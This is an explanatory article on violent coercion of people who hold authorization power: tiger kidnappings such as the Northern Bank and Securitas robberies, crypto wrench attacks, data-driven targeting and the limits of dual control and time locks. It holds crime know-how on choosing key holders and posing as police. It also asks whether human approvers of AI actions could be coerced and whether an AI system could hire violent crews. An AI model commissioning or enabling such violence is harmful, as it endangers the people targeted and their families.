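# Physical coercion of people who can authorize: tiger kidnappings, crypto wrench attacks and the human approvers of AI actions

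## What it means to coerce a person who can authorize

Physical coercion of people who can authorize is the use or threat of violence to make someone open, transfer or approve something the attacker cannot reach alone. A vault may resist drills and a good cipher may resist any computer, but the bank must still be able to open the vault and the data's owner to decrypt the data. People who can lawfully do this have authorization power, the ability to make a guarded action happen by giving their own key, code, signature or approval.

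Tiger kidnappings and wrench attacks are two crimes of this kind with a record long enough to study. In a tiger kidnapping, criminals take a hostage to force another person, usually an employee, to commit a crime such as emptying an employer's vault. The employee is typically a key holder, someone with a key or code needed to reach the employer's cash or other guarded assets. A wrench attack uses violence or threats to make someone hand over cryptocurrency or the means of access to it. In both crimes, attackers may go after a proxy target, a relative or associate they endanger to put pressure on the person who can authorize.

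The authorization the attackers obtain is genuine, because the right person enters the right code. This is the main difficulty in preventing these crimes, since passwords, fingerprints and badges establish who is acting but not whether that person is acting freely.

### The two crimes inside a tiger kidnapping

In October 2006, three armed men broke into the home of a post office employee in County Tyrone, Northern Ireland, and abducted her friend. They ordered the employee to bring cash from the post office to another member of the gang. She handed it over, and they released the friend unharmed. RANE (2006), a risk-analysis firm, described the case as one of several in Ireland within a few weeks. The gang used the first crime, the abduction, to force the employee to commit a second on their behalf, taking her employer's money against her own will.

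According to *Tiger Kidnappings* (2018), an article by the insurer AXA XL, British police coined the name "tiger kidnapping" because the gangs watch their victims for a long time before striking, as a tiger stalks prey. The article dates the first recorded case to 1972 but doesn't identify it. RANE traces the method to the Irish Republican Army, which seized people to make others place truck bombs at targets.

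The UK National Crime Agency's *Kidnap and extortion* page gives the most useful working definition. It includes cases where the kidnappers only claim to hold a hostage, since a threat can work on an employee who believes it even if the supposed hostage is safe at home. In this definition, the important element is that the person under pressure has "immediate and unrestricted access" to what the kidnappers want. Most defenses against the crime try to remove that kind of access, for example by making the employee wait until morning or ask a colleague in another city.

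The law mostly doesn't use the term "tiger kidnap." IFSEC Insider's *Eye of the tiger* (2008), a security-trade account presenting the views of the consultancy Control Risks, called it a label for a collection of offenses and noted that the press often reports the same events as raids or heists. An Irish opposition party tried to write it into statute. The Oireachtas' *Criminal Justice (Aggravated False Imprisonment) Bill 2012* (2012), as introduced, described holding people hostage "as collateral" until the victim meets a criminal organization's demands, and proposed a minimum sentence of ten years in most cases. Its definition covered only theft. The insurer's article has a broader definition, under which the forced crime could also be a killing or a terrorist attack, and this fits the Irish Republican Army precedent better.

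### How it differs from robbery, ransom, bribery and deception

In English law, a robber steals and, immediately before or during the theft, uses force or the fear of it in order to steal (West Yorkshire Police, *Commercial robbery*). A robber at a counter can take only what is within reach at the time. Tiger kidnappers commit the violence in one place and the theft in another, and the violence gives them an employee's access to things that no robber at the counter could reach.

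Kidnapping for ransom also uses a hostage, but the people under pressure pay with their own money, and they usually need time to raise it. The National Crime Agency's example is a wealthy family told to find £8 million. What the agency calls express kidnap is closer to the wrench attack. The captors march a victim to a cash machine and make the victim withdraw the maximum, several times if necessary. The money is the victim's own and is available at once. Only the withdrawal limit stops the captors from emptying the account in one go, and a cryptocurrency wallet may have no such limit.

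Coercion differs from bribery and deception, which can also get a vault opened. A bribed employee chooses to help and expects to profit, while a deceived one does not know what is going on. A coerced key holder knows the act is wrong and gains nothing by it, but does it under threat. Checking employees' honesty and training them to recognize fraud therefore do little against coercion.

Some cases cross these boundaries. In January 1876 a gang broke into the home of the cashier of the Northampton National Bank in Massachusetts, handcuffed the seven people in the house and interrogated the cashier for the vault combination, which only he knew. According to Mass Moments' *Northampton Bank Receives Ransom Note*, he first gave a false number, then the real one, believing it was useless without a key. The gang already had a copy of the key from a corrupt employee of the safe company, and stole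 about $1.6 million in cash and securities.

That was almost a century before the "first recorded" tiger kidnapping, and it already involved a captive household and a bank employee. But the cashier gave up a secret and the gang did the stealing, whereas the post office employee in County Tyrone had to carry out the theft herself. An attacker may want a secret or an act, and a defense against one may not help against the other. For instance, changing a vault's combination makes a stolen one useless, but it doesn't protect an employee whom a gang can send to the vault.

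### The $5 wrench and the custody of cryptocurrency

The term "wrench attack" comes from a comic by xkcd, a webcomic popular with programmers. Two villains imagine building a million-dollar computer to break a laptop's encryption, but find the encryption too strong. In the second panel, labeled as what would actually happen, they plan to drug the laptop's owner and hit him with a $5 wrench until he tells them the password. Schneier (2009) posted the comic on a well-known security blog that February, in *xkcd on Cryptanalysis*, and one reader commented that the weakest link in the chain was "made of meat". Bitcoin launched the same year, and its users later adopted the phrase.

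They had reason to, because of the way people hold cryptocurrency. The coins are entries in a shared ledger that many computers maintain, and an owner moves them by signing a transaction with a private key, a long secret number. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin from the SEC, the US securities regulator, explains that a crypto wallet stores these keys, not the assets themselves. Nobody can replace a lost private key, so many wallets also generate a seed phrase, a sequence of words that restores access if the device breaks. Anyone else who learns the words gets the same access. A hardware wallet is a small device that keeps the private key offline. Ledger, whose co-founder David Balland was abducted in January 2025, makes them. The device protects well against a remote hacker but very little against someone threatening its owner in person. A multi-signature wallet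 divides control by requiring a minimum number of signatures from a larger set, such as two out of three.

A bank stands between payer and payee and can hold a payment that looks wrong. When the owner of a self-held wallet signs a transfer, the network checks that the signature is valid and records the transfer, and usually nobody can reverse it. The exceptions involve an intermediary of some kind. *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024) includes two cases in which the coerced transfer passed through an exchange with a 24-hour delay, which gave the victims time to stop it. *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026), a survey by the blockchain security firm CertiK, describes a kidnapping in Malaysia in April 2026 in which a family paid 3 million USDT, a token pegged to the dollar. The authorities later froze and recovered 2.46 million of it.

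### A legal definition of the wrench attack

Ordekian and colleagues found no definition of a wrench attack in legislation or scholarship, so a criminal-law specialist on their team developed one from English and French law. They define it as the physical targeting of cryptocurrency owners, by force or the threat of force or harm, with the intention of gaining unlawful possession of their cryptocurrency. The definition combines an offense against property with one against a person. They then break it into the elements a court would work through.

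| Element | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Property | Cryptocurrency, or means of access such as keys, passwords and seed phrases |
| Belonging to another | The attacker knows that another person or a company possesses or controls the property |
| Act | Deliberate conduct, such as burglary, kidnapping or blackmail |
| Result | The victim loses the property, permanently or for a long time, and the attacker takes it over |
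| Causation | The force or threat brought about the loss |
| Intent | The attacker means to deprive the victim of the funds or the means of access |
| Attempt | The conduct fails, for example because the wallet is empty or the victim does not give in |

A wrench attack differs from a fraud or a hack mainly in that the coins must move because of the force. The definition also excludes attacks on physical infrastructure and insider threats that do not target an individual's cryptocurrency.

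The definition refers to owners, yet the 105 attacks that the team drew from news reports include three raids on cryptocurrency firms in which the attackers assaulted employees, who presumably did not own the coins. The treatment of success is also inconsistent. Under the list of elements, an attacker who obtains the means of access but fails to move the coins has made only an attempt, while the analysis of outcomes counts obtaining the means of access as a success. Any success rate taken from the data therefore depends a little on which rule the coders followed.

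CertiK's working definition is wider in that it expressly includes forcing a victim to pressure a third party into compliance, which matters for proxy targets. CertiK also counts ransoms, so its survey lists the Malaysian kidnapping as a wrench attack, although a police force might record it as an ordinary kidnapping for ransom. Counts from different bodies therefore cover slightly different sets of crimes.

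### Dual control and time locks

A bank can prevent one person from opening the vault immediately by requiring a second person or a delay. Both remedies date from the nineteenth century, and their inventors had coercion in mind.

Dual control requires two people to act together to carry out a guarded action. In 1868 the American lockmaker James Sargent patented a design with two locks on one door, which a bank could set to different combinations and entrust to different people. The Hagley Museum, which holds the patent model, quotes his explanation that "burglars sometimes force the single holder of the combination" to go to the bank and unlock the vault. The design also stopped either holder from stealing alone.

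A time lock is a device or rule that delays an action for a set period, whoever requests it. Sargent (1875), in *Improvement in time-locks*, made the same complaint about key and combination locks, that burglars could coerce whoever held the key or combination. His solution was to pair such a lock with a clockwork one. The banker set a dial to the number of hours the vault should stay shut, such as from Saturday night to Monday morning, and no one could open it until then. Bankers at first disliked a lock that kept them out of their own vaults. A series of robberies in the late 1860s, in which criminals kidnapped bank managers, changed their minds, according to Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks*. They were soon paying about $400 for a time lock, which, according to My Time Machines' *A brief history of the time lock industry*, could match the price of the safe.

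*Improvement in combined time and combination locks* (McDuffee, 1876) combines a time lock with a second combination held by the bank's president. The cashier could open the safe alone after a set hour, but before then he needed the president too. Burglars who seized the cashier at night would gain nothing, because he "cannot be compelled to open the safe, as he cannot open it alone". They would have to seize more people than they could safely manage.

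The argument is sound for the money, but a control that makes compliance impossible protects people mainly when attackers know about it beforehand and stay away. In September 1876 the James gang raided a bank in Northfield, Minnesota, and the acting cashier, Joseph Lee Heywood, insisted that a time lock prevented him from opening the safe. The OCC's *Attack on Northfield National Bank*, a history by the US national bank regulator, records that the safe was unlocked. The robbers believed Heywood, never tried the safe door and left with $26.70, but they shot him dead.

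Security advisers also disagree about how well dual control protects against tiger kidnappings. RANE argued that a two-person rule forces kidnappers to run two operations at once or choose another victim, because no single target is enough. IFSEC Insider was more doubtful about time locks and about dual control within the same building, because a colleague who learns that a hostage's life is at stake may help. It preferred a second controller at a remote site, with a clear procedure for signaling duress. The two positions are compatible if the protection depends on the second person's independence, since a colleague at the next desk is less independent than a two-person rule implies.

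Cryptocurrency has versions of both devices, since a multi-signature wallet is dual control in software and a withdrawal delay is a time lock. CertiK recommends both because an owner who can move everything alone can be forced to do so. But owners have to choose these controls themselves and put up with the inconvenience, and this is the difference between the two groups of victims that matters most for what follows. A bank employee controls an employer's assets, usually together with colleagues, under rules that the employer can tighten after each loss. A cryptocurrency holder often controls a personal fortune alone, with no employer to require a second signature and no colleague to notice that something is wrong.

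Some organizations now let AI systems act on their own up to a point and require a person's consent for anything beyond it. That person, the approver, has the power to authorize, much as a cashier or a cryptocurrency holder does. Could an attacker use violence to force an approver to consent, and is the approver more like an employee among colleagues or an owner alone with a key?

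## How attackers choose the person and hire the crew

According to an IFSEC Insider article based on work by Control Risks, the bank employees most at risk of tiger kidnapping were not senior managers, who were the least likely to give a gang the access it wanted. Supervisors, office managers and counter clerks were more at risk because they had access to the money as part of their ordinary work. Attackers who want cryptocurrency tend to pick a founder or a visibly rich investor instead. They mostly need to know who owns the cryptocurrency, which they can find out without going near the person, whereas a bank gang needs to know which employees can get to the money.

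### Watching bank staff

Gangs followed employees from work to home over long periods to learn their routines. To get inside information about the business, some recruited or coerced an employee. Others went to the premises as ordinary visitors, or overheard staff talking about work in a bar or a taxi. One defendant allegedly filmed a building's layout with a hidden camera. The offenders usually lived in the area where they struck, and Control Risks believed this helped them recruit informers.

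Gangs also learned from this research which employee could persuade a colleague to bypass dual control, an ability that has little to do with rank. A well-liked supervisor could be more useful to a gang than a higher-ranking manager with twice the access, but only someone who knew the office could tell the gang that.

All this preparation took effort and exposed a gang to discovery before it had gained anything. The cases that Control Risks studied involved at least three offenders, and some involved between 15 and 20. Control Risks believed that many gangs gave up while they were still watching their targets, and that employers and police had their best chance of preventing the crime at this stage.

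Control Risks sells advice on such threats, and the account does not give the number of cases on which it based its ranking of who was at risk. But the ranking fits the National Crime Agency's emphasis on immediate access.

### Known holders and their relatives

The founder of a cryptocurrency company is easy to identify and may control a large sum alone. Fortune (2025) described the abduction of Ledger's David Balland as one of a series of similar cases, including that of Dean Skurka, the head of Canada's largest crypto company, two months earlier. In February 2026, intruders tried and failed to reach the head of the French arm of Binance, a large crypto exchange, at home.

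Most French victims are less prominent. SIRASCO, the French judicial police's intelligence service on organized crime, described them in a confidential memo dated 15 January 2026, according to CoinGeek's *Rise in wrench attacks tied to foreign networks* (2026). DL News' *France crypto kidnappings linked to overseas kingpins, police say* (2026) reports that the typical victim is a man between 20 and 35 who is active in crypto as an investor, entrepreneur or influencer. Police believe organizers often learn of his wealth from TikTok, YouTube or Instagram, where many victims show it off, and that the same videos reveal his habits and his family's. CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* also describes victims whose coins come from tax evasion or the grey market, and who can't go to the police without incriminating themselves.

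Attackers increasingly target relatives or acquaintances of the person who can authorize a transfer. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, found that such attacks rose from almost none in 2021 to between 25 and 30% of cases by early 2026. In France the share was above 40%, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). In May 2025 a gang tried to seize the daughter and grandson of Pierre Noizat, the head of the crypto firm Paymium, in broad daylight in Paris. *France is experiencing wave of crypto assault* (Garcia, 2026) reported the arrest of five people for allegedly dousing an influencer's father in gasoline.

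In *Mother and daughter captives rescued by passerby in France's latest crypto-linked kidnapping*, Bairin and Stockwell describe the abduction of a 35-year-old magistrate and her elderly mother, whom the kidnappers held in a garage for 30 hours. The magistrate's partner, an associate in a start-up with crypto activities, received a picture of her and a threat to mutilate her unless he paid. The kidnappers apparently wanted only his money, not the use of her considerable authority as a magistrate.

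Choosing people for their apparent wealth also leads to mistakes. DL News reported that in January 2026 a gang in the Isère region tortured a 74-year-old man because they wrongly assumed that his son was a crypto millionaire. A bank gang could watch an employee to confirm that he opened the branch each morning, but watching a man doesn't show whether his son owns bitcoin. A victim who has nothing to hand over can't end the attack by giving in.

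Attackers who break into homes will mostly find residents there. It therefore proves little that 93% of French victims were local residents and not tourists, a figure Chainalysis takes as a sign of careful reconnaissance.

### From watching people to buying records

Attackers can now do most of their research on a target from a desk. CertiK considers the main change of 2026 to be a move toward "data-driven targeting", in which attackers combine leaked databases with public information. They can then learn a person's address, family and approximate wealth before anyone visits their street.

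The law requires some of these records. Know-your-customer rules make exchanges verify their customers' identities, so exchanges hold names, addresses and identity documents. Since 1 January 2026, the European Union directive DAC8 has also required crypto service providers to report customers' transactions to tax authorities, which exchange the data across borders. A file that links a name and address to a fortune can replace weeks of surveillance, although governments naturally want to track money, as Olejnik's *Physical attacks on crypto holders* accepts.

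After a leak at Ledger in 2020, hundreds of thousands of customer records with addresses and phone numbers appeared online. These identified people who had probably bought a device for storing cryptocurrency, but not how much they stored on it.

Waltio, a French company that calculates taxes on cryptocurrency, held more revealing data. On 21 January 2026 an attacker sent the company a sample of its users' records and tried to extort money. Waltio (2026) told its users that the data was of the kind it used to produce tax reports, and that it had noticed no clear trace of a mass extraction before the attacker made contact. ForkLog (2026), citing the newspaper Le Parisien, reported that hackers from the Shiny Hunters group had taken data from 50,000 accounts, out of about 150,000 users. According to Waltio's *Security Notice* (2026), nobody had broken into its current production systems.

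Attackers may have taken the data earlier. A file that surfaced on 24 December 2025 referred to 5,000 potential Waltio accounts. Raymond, in *Exclusive. Waltio*, reported an intrusion in early 2025 that the company had never disclosed, and wrote that criminal groups were now using its customer file. This is one outlet's claim. If it is right, some users may have been exposed for most of a year before anyone warned them.

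Employees can also leak records. According to CertiK, customer support insiders at the exchange Kraken recorded internal systems that displayed client data, and an extortion attempt followed. Criminals have advertised on the dark web for crypto platform employees willing to provide access or customer information. In a tiger kidnapping, a corrupt insider often works for the same employer as the victim, and the employer can vet and supervise both, but a crypto holder can't vet or supervise the tax office clerk or support agent who opens their file.

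Holders cannot keep their data from the state either, and the state also leaks data. In August 2026 hackers called ZeroBytes took data on at least 678,000 people and businesses from the French tax authority. They said they had sold files to "two people" for thousands of euros, according to RTL's *Les fichiers ont été vendus à "deux personnes"* (2026), but Boursorama's *Piratage du fisc* (2026) called their statements unverifiable. In late September Atlantico (2026) reported, with some sarcasm, that France's highest administrative court had judged the risk of a leak "very low" even as the tax authority was receiving crypto data in bulk under DAC8.

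Attackers can also use leaked data to find victims who don't own cryptocurrency. Cybermalveillance.gouv.fr (2026), the French government's service for victims of cybercrime, linked data leaks to burglaries of members of the French shooting federation and to visits from fake police officers, who presumably wanted guns. Attackers can use any list of people who have something worth taking, including one that an organization keeps for innocent reasons.

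### How much the leaks explain

The best-known case of a corrupt insider involves a 32-year-old employee at the tax office in Bobigny, near Paris, whom the press calls Ghalia C. Police arrested her in June 2025. Investigators found that she had used internal tax software to look up cryptocurrency specialists, prison guards, health inspectors, a judge and the billionaire Vincent Bolloré. They also found cash deposits and Western Union transfers in her bank accounts.

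IMI Daily's *French Tax Official Sold Cryptocurrency Investor Data to Criminal Networks* presents the sale of investors' data as a fact in its headline but, correctly, as an allegation in its text. The charges for which the Paris court was holding the official concern an assault on a prison guard, whom three men attacked at home in September 2024. She admits passing on information but says she didn't know what the men would do with it. The court refused to release her in January 2026 but did not rule on her guilt.

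Her admission therefore covers the guard's case. Investigators found that she had also looked up crypto investors, and she was accused of selling what she found, but no court had upheld that accusation at that point. Neither IMI Daily nor Protos' *No release for French tax agent who gave crypto investor details* links a file she opened to a particular wrench attack.

Chainalysis nevertheless considers leaked data the most likely cause of the French wave. Its argument, as The Block reports it, is based largely on timing. Attacks in France rose from about 1.9 a month in 2025 to about 4.6 a month in the first half of 2026, after the authorities made the tax case public and Waltio disclosed its breach, both in January. Infosecurity Magazine's *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (2026) gives a more cautious version of the firm's view, that the tax leak could explain the increase.

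The tax case doesn't fit the timing of the rise well. Publicity about a prosecution gives criminals no new data, and Olejnik notes that the press had already covered the investigation in July 2025. The alleged theft dates from 2024, and the official was in custody from mid-2025. If her files caused the rise, someone must have kept them for a year or more before using them. Waltio's breach fits better, because its data may have begun to circulate around the end of 2025. But France has had several large leaks, including one at the employment agency France Travail and another that exposed identity data on up to 19 million people, and timing alone can't separate their effects.

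Chainalysis also describes the French attacks as less selective and less often successful than those of earlier years, even though good files on rich holders should have made attackers more accurate. This is a guess, but the leaks may have given long lists of names to many people, including some who couldn't tell which names were worth targeting.

French authorities say in general terms that kidnappers use leaked data. The Ministère de l'Intérieur's *Rapport annuel sur la cybercriminalité 2026* (2026) describes the 2025 kidnappings as combining physical violence with the exploitation of digital sources, particularly leaks. The Région de Gendarmerie du Grand-Est's *Enlèvements et rançons en cryptomonnaie* (2026) lists mass data theft and social media as sources of information on targets. Investigators can examine suspects' phones, so their statements are stronger evidence than a comparison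 of dates. But these general statements don't connect a named leak to a named kidnapping, and CertiK concedes that its data can't show how often attackers use information from insiders.

### Organizer, coordinator and crew

The person who buys the data rarely carries out the attack. CertiK describes groups with three layers. Organizers choose the targets, pay for information and control how the proceeds are laundered. Local coordinators recruit people and arrange vehicles and places to hold a victim. The crew at the bottom are often young men who answered an offer on a messaging app and work for a fixed fee.

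SIRASCO's memo describes much the same pattern and adds that the organizers usually direct attacks from outside France. They deal directly with intermediaries in the country, who hire people under 30. Some recruits intimidate potential victims online, while others carry out the kidnapping or guard the captive.

By contrast, the bank gangs that Control Risks described drew on networks of career criminals and usually came from the area. A local gang leader had to trust accomplices who could identify him. An organizer abroad can avoid that problem by hiding his identity from the crew.

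DL News' *Wrench attacks often carried out by 'cannon fodder' thugs* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the broadcaster Franceinfo. Franceinfo spoke to a man whose attackers believed his son held large amounts of cryptocurrency. The crew were between 19 and 23 and joked during the attack. A man giving them instructions by phone sounded angrier and ordered them to cut off the victim's finger. Police arrested the crew immediately after they released their hostage. One of Franceinfo's sources called such recruits "cannon fodder", and they typically earn a few thousand euros.

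CertiK reports that some crew members take part because someone has threatened to hurt them or their relatives. In those cases, the organizer coerces them in much the same way as they coerce the victim.

A crew may know the organizer only by a screen name. DL News' *French police record 135 crypto kidnapping cases since 2023* (2026) describes three suspects in the abduction of a woman and her 67-year-old mother. According to detectives, the suspects admitted that someone calling himself "Hermano", Spanish for "brother", had recruited them on Telegram. Police found one of them, a 17-year-old, at his family's home a few days after the attack and caught the other two as they tried to board a bus to Spain.

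The assault on the prison guard followed a similar pattern, although it grew out of a dispute over mobile phones found in a prison cell and had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. The three attackers reportedly received €800, and the tax official is accused of supplying the guard's home address. Her lawyer says she doesn't know who the instigator was, but the attorney general maintains that she is refusing to name him, as Protos reports.

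Europol, the European Union's police agency, calls this kind of trade "violence as a service" and set up a task force against it in April 2025. The client pays, and a recruiter finds people online, often teenagers, to commit the attack. The client needs money and a way to send instructions, but he doesn't have to be strong, live nearby or be known to the people he hires. This raises the question, covered in a later section, of whether an AI system could be the client.

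### Young crews and poor preparation

In May 2025, French prosecutors charged 25 people over several kidnappings and attempted kidnappings, including the attempt on Noizat's family. They were aged 16 to 23, and six were minors, according to Digital Watch's *France cracks down on organised kidnapping ring targeting crypto leaders*. By late April 2026, prosecutors had charged 88 people, ten of them minors, in 12 open investigations, according to a prosecutors' statement reported in The Block's *French prosecutors charge 88 individuals linked to crypto wrench attacks* (2026). Courts had placed 75 of them in pretrial detention.

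French police arrested about 200 people between January and the middle of 2026. CertiK puts the number of minors among them at "several dozen", so minors may have made up a larger share of those arrested than of those charged by April. But the two groups aren't strictly comparable, because prosecutors may not charge everyone police arrest.

SIRASCO found that the young recruits tended to have records for theft, violence or drug trafficking. Channels TV's *France arrests five over cryptocurrency kidnapping* (2025) describes a group of suspects in which three adults had long records and the one minor had already committed aggravated theft. Some recruits also take part in more than one attack. Prosecutors charged three men aged 25 to 30 over a kidnapping in Savoie in November 2025, and charged two of them with a similar attack a few weeks later on the other side of the country. Vanessa Perrée,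 who heads the organized-crime prosecution office, said her staff had identified several people involved in more than one case, and that structured networks were behind them.

Crews with experience of violence can still be poorly prepared. The Paris prosecutor's office described an attack on 13 April 2026 in the Yonne, southeast of the capital (Parquet de Paris, 2026). Four masked men entered a family's home shortly after seven in the morning, tied the father to a chair and demanded $400,000 in cryptocurrency. They beat him and threatened to mutilate him, then discovered that the transfer would take seven days and that nobody could shorten the delay. They drove off with his partner and their 11-year-old child. The father got free and told a friend, who alerted the police. Gendarmes freed the hostages from a hotel near Paris at six the next morning and arrested seven men.

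Whoever planned that attack had learned or guessed that the family owned cryptocurrency, but did not know how they held it. The crew learned of the time lock too late for it to deter them, and responded by taking hostages. Leaked records are likely to leave the same gap, because a tax file may list what a person owns without showing what controls protect it. Bank gangs, by contrast, put their effort into learning what controls a bank has.

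The way attackers handle stolen coins suggests that their skill varies widely. According to Chainalysis' analysis, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, some send the money straight to large exchanges, where investigators can trace it most easily. Others try to hide its path, and a few appear to have links to larger criminal networks. In one case the money reached a laundering service associated with drug cartels. The variation may reflect differences between organizers more than between crews, since the organizers usually control the laundering. The public also knows most about the crews that police have caught, which are probably not the most careful ones.

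### Attacks after the arrests

An organizer who loses a crew can hire another, so French investigators have also looked for the people giving the orders. In June 2025, Moroccan authorities arrested Badiss Mohammed Bajjou, whom press reports described as a suspected organizer of several crypto kidnappings. The French interior ministry's *Rapport annuel sur la cybercriminalité 2025* (2025) opened by reporting that, after months of pursuit, police in Morocco had caught the presumed organizer of the recent attacks.

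CertiK found no reduction in attacks after the arrest of Bajjou, their presumed organizer, and its count for France in the first half of 2026 was more than three times that of a year earlier. The arrest may still have prevented some attacks, but since they increased after it, they can hardly have depended on him alone. CertiK suggests that several groups or independent offenders may be at work. Its worldwide count fell in May and June 2026, which the firm thinks may reflect police pressure, better precautions or late reporting.

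Criminal networks also replace one another quickly. Europol's *Blueprint of criminal opportunism* follows up on the 821 networks that the agency listed in 2024 as the most threatening in the European Union. Two years later, 76% of them had dropped off the list and 533 new ones had joined it. These figures cover organized crime in general. A network can leave the list because police broke it up, it changed form, or Europol now considers it less dangerous. The 198 that remained were mostly of an older type, with a fixed hierarchy and several lines of business.

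## How hostage-takers made bank staff open vaults

In the cases IFSEC Insider described, gangs that questioned a key holder and then went in alone mostly failed, because they couldn't turn off the alarms or open the safes. In Belfast in 2004, Tonbridge in 2006 and Dublin in 2009, the gangs instead made an employee let them in or bring the money out. They stole more than £80 million in total.

### Northern Bank, Belfast, December 2004

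Northern Bank kept the cash for its 95 branches and hundreds of cash machines in an underground vault at its headquarters in central Belfast. Just before Christmas the vault was unusually full. The bank used dual control, so opening the vault required two key holders. For the late shift on Monday 20 December they were Kevin McMullan, an assistant manager, and Chris Ward, a junior colleague in his early twenties.

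On the Sunday evening, three masked men came to Ward's home on the western edge of the city and took him away while the gang held his family there. RTÉ's *Ward acquitted of Northern Bank robbery* reports that two men posing as police officers had by then reached McMullan's isolated house in County Down. They told him that a relative had been in a car crash. Once inside, they put a gun to his head, and the gang blindfolded his wife, Kyran, and took her away. Ward's captors later brought him to the house, where the gang went over the next day's plan with both men.

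McMullan told Belfast Crown Court in 2008 that the men had repeatedly threatened to kill his wife if anything went wrong, and that he had believed them (*Northern Bank official tells of threats to kill wife*, The Irish Times).

The bank had tried to prepare its staff for tiger kidnappings. The Irish Times' *Gang in £26.5m robbery 'very cold', says witness* reports that employees had attended a talk on the subject, after which some key holders got alarms and panic buttons at home. McMullan had panic buttons in his kitchen and bedroom and an intercom at the front door. He accepted that he should have used the intercom, but he had thought a police officer was outside. He also agreed that the talk had been overdone and had perhaps caused more fear. Telling staff what such gangs do to hostages may also make the gangs' threats easier to believe.

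The two men went to work around noon on Monday. The gang had told McMullan he would have to be a "fantastic actor", and he sent other staff home early. At 6 p.m. Ward walked out with about £1 million in a bag and handed it to a man in the street. Police believed this was a rehearsal, which would also have shown the gang whether anyone had raised the alarm. An hour later the two men began loading crates of banknotes into a white van, telling security staff they were taking out rubbish. The van came back for a second load at about 8 p.m. According to the police account in *A perfect crime* (Pogatchnik, 2004), no member of the gang went inside the bank.

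The security staff saw two familiar colleagues at work and let the van in. But a couple in the street became suspicious and alerted traffic wardens at 8.10 p.m. The Irish Times' *Charge of 'botched' police job on bank raid denied* reports that two police officers on foot arrived eight minutes later. The van had left three minutes earlier, and the officers saw no evidence of a crime.

Ward and McMullan locked up, set the alarms and drove to Ward's house, where gang members were still guarding his family. The gang members left at about nine. Kyran McMullan's captors abandoned her in a forest. *Hostage thought she would die, court told*, in The Irish Times, reports her testimony that she lay face down and waited for them to shoot her. She then stumbled through the dark to a house and raised the alarm. The gang had taken about £26.5 million by the time the police properly learned of the robbery,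 two or three hours after their patrol had looked at the empty street.

The Independent Monitoring Commission (2005), which reported to the British and Irish governments on paramilitary activity, concluded that the Provisional IRA had planned and carried out the robbery. The IRA denied it. A financial adviser eventually pleaded guilty to laundering some of the money, but no court has convicted anyone of the robbery itself.

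### Two key holders under the same threat

RANE argued that dual control forces kidnappers to run two operations at once or look for another victim. In Belfast the gang ran two operations. Detectives were looking for about 20 people, according to The Independent's *Bank robbers posed as police to fool families*. The second key made the crime more difficult and might have been enough to protect a small branch, but it didn't protect a vault holding so much cash that the gang needed two van loads to take it.

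Dual control works much better against dishonest staff than against hostage-taking. Suppose one key holder in a hundred would steal from the vault. If the bank pairs key holders at random, and one person's dishonesty has nothing to do with the other's, about one pair in 10,000 will consist of two thieves. A gang that holds both key holders' families hostage gives both the same reason to comply at the same time, so the rarity of dishonest pairs no longer protects the vault.

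The two men could also pressure each other. McMullan testified that when the gang left them alone, Ward talked about his parents and brother and kept saying they should do whatever they needed to. If either man had refused, he would have endangered the other's family as well as his own.

Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, use the robbery to warn managers of nuclear facilities that background checks don't solve the problem of insiders, because even honest employees will act to protect their families. They also use it to warn that insiders may work together. Many nuclear security systems are designed to withstand only one insider, and in a survey of nuclear security experts nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Bunn and Sagan recommend that, wherever possible, a system should withstand a small group of insiders working together.

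They count Northern Bank as an insider conspiracy, an odd label for two men acting under threats to their families. The label makes sense to a vault designer, because two keys open the vault whether the people holding them are greedy or terrified. But it leaves out that a gang can create such a "conspiracy" overnight between people who have never thought of stealing. A manager watching for growing resentment or suspicious friendships among employees would get no warning.

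The gang needed to know whom to seize. McMullan insisted at the trial that he hadn't known Ward was the second key holder for that shift until the gang brought him to the house, according to Irish Examiner's *Seized banker denies knowing keyholder rota*, but the gang evidently knew. Detectives also said that its questions to the two men showed knowledge of the bank and its systems. Anyone who saw the staff rota, an ordinary office document, could have learned from it which two families to threaten.

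The Northern Bank gang took hostages for both key holders, but a gang doesn't always need to do that to defeat dual control. It can pick one employee who can talk colleagues into helping, which is why Control Risks found two-person rules on a single site less effective against this crime. The consultancy also advised having security guards report to a manager outside the site, so that a coerced site manager couldn't use his authority to make them help. In Belfast, the guards had accepted a story from an assistant manager they knew. Fourteen months later in Tonbridge, the person at the door had to decide whether to let in the head of the depot.

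### Securitas, Tonbridge, February 2006

The security company Securitas ran a depot in Tonbridge, Kent, where staff sorted and stored banknotes around the clock. Its manager, Colin Dixon, had been trained in precautions against kidnapping. He didn't tell colleagues where he lived, and he varied his route to work and the car he drove. If the police stopped him, he was supposed to stay in his car, hand over a note explaining his job and follow the officers to a police station.

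On the evening of 21 February 2006, a car with flashing blue lights pulled Dixon over. Two men in police uniform asked him to get into their car, and he did. They handcuffed him and drove off, and only later revealed that they weren't police. They then went to his home and told his wife, Lynn, that he had crashed his car. She went with them, taking the couple's young child. The gang took the whole family to a farm, where they questioned Dixon about the depot and warned him that his family's lives depended on what he did.

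They reached the depot at 1.21 am, with Lynn Dixon and the child in the back of a lorry. The manager walked to the pedestrian entrance with a man dressed as a policeman and rang the bell. An inexperienced control room operator saw him with an officer and let them both in, without asking why he had come back in the middle of the night. The fake policeman overpowered the operator, and the manager opened the gate for the vehicles.

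The entrance was an airlock with a staffed control room, which was a strong defense against strangers. But when the boss was at the door, it depended on a new employee being willing to keep him waiting outside while checking his story. Few people would do that unless their employer had clearly told them that they must and that the boss couldn't punish them for it.

Once the gang was inside, the crime became an armed robbery. They tied up 14 workers. Dixon urged the workers to do as they were told, and nobody pressed an alarm. One worker, whom the gang ordered to drive a power lifter, resisted by crashing it repeatedly and then wedging it against the loading bay so that nobody could use it. The robbers had to load much of the cash by hand.

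The gang left at 2.44 with £52,996,760, the largest cash robbery in British history. They left behind another £154 million that wouldn't fit in the lorry. They had locked the staff, Lynn Dixon and the child in empty cash cages and ordered them not to move. The staff waited until they were sure the robbers had gone, then set off the alarm at 3.15, almost two hours after Dixon had rung the bell.

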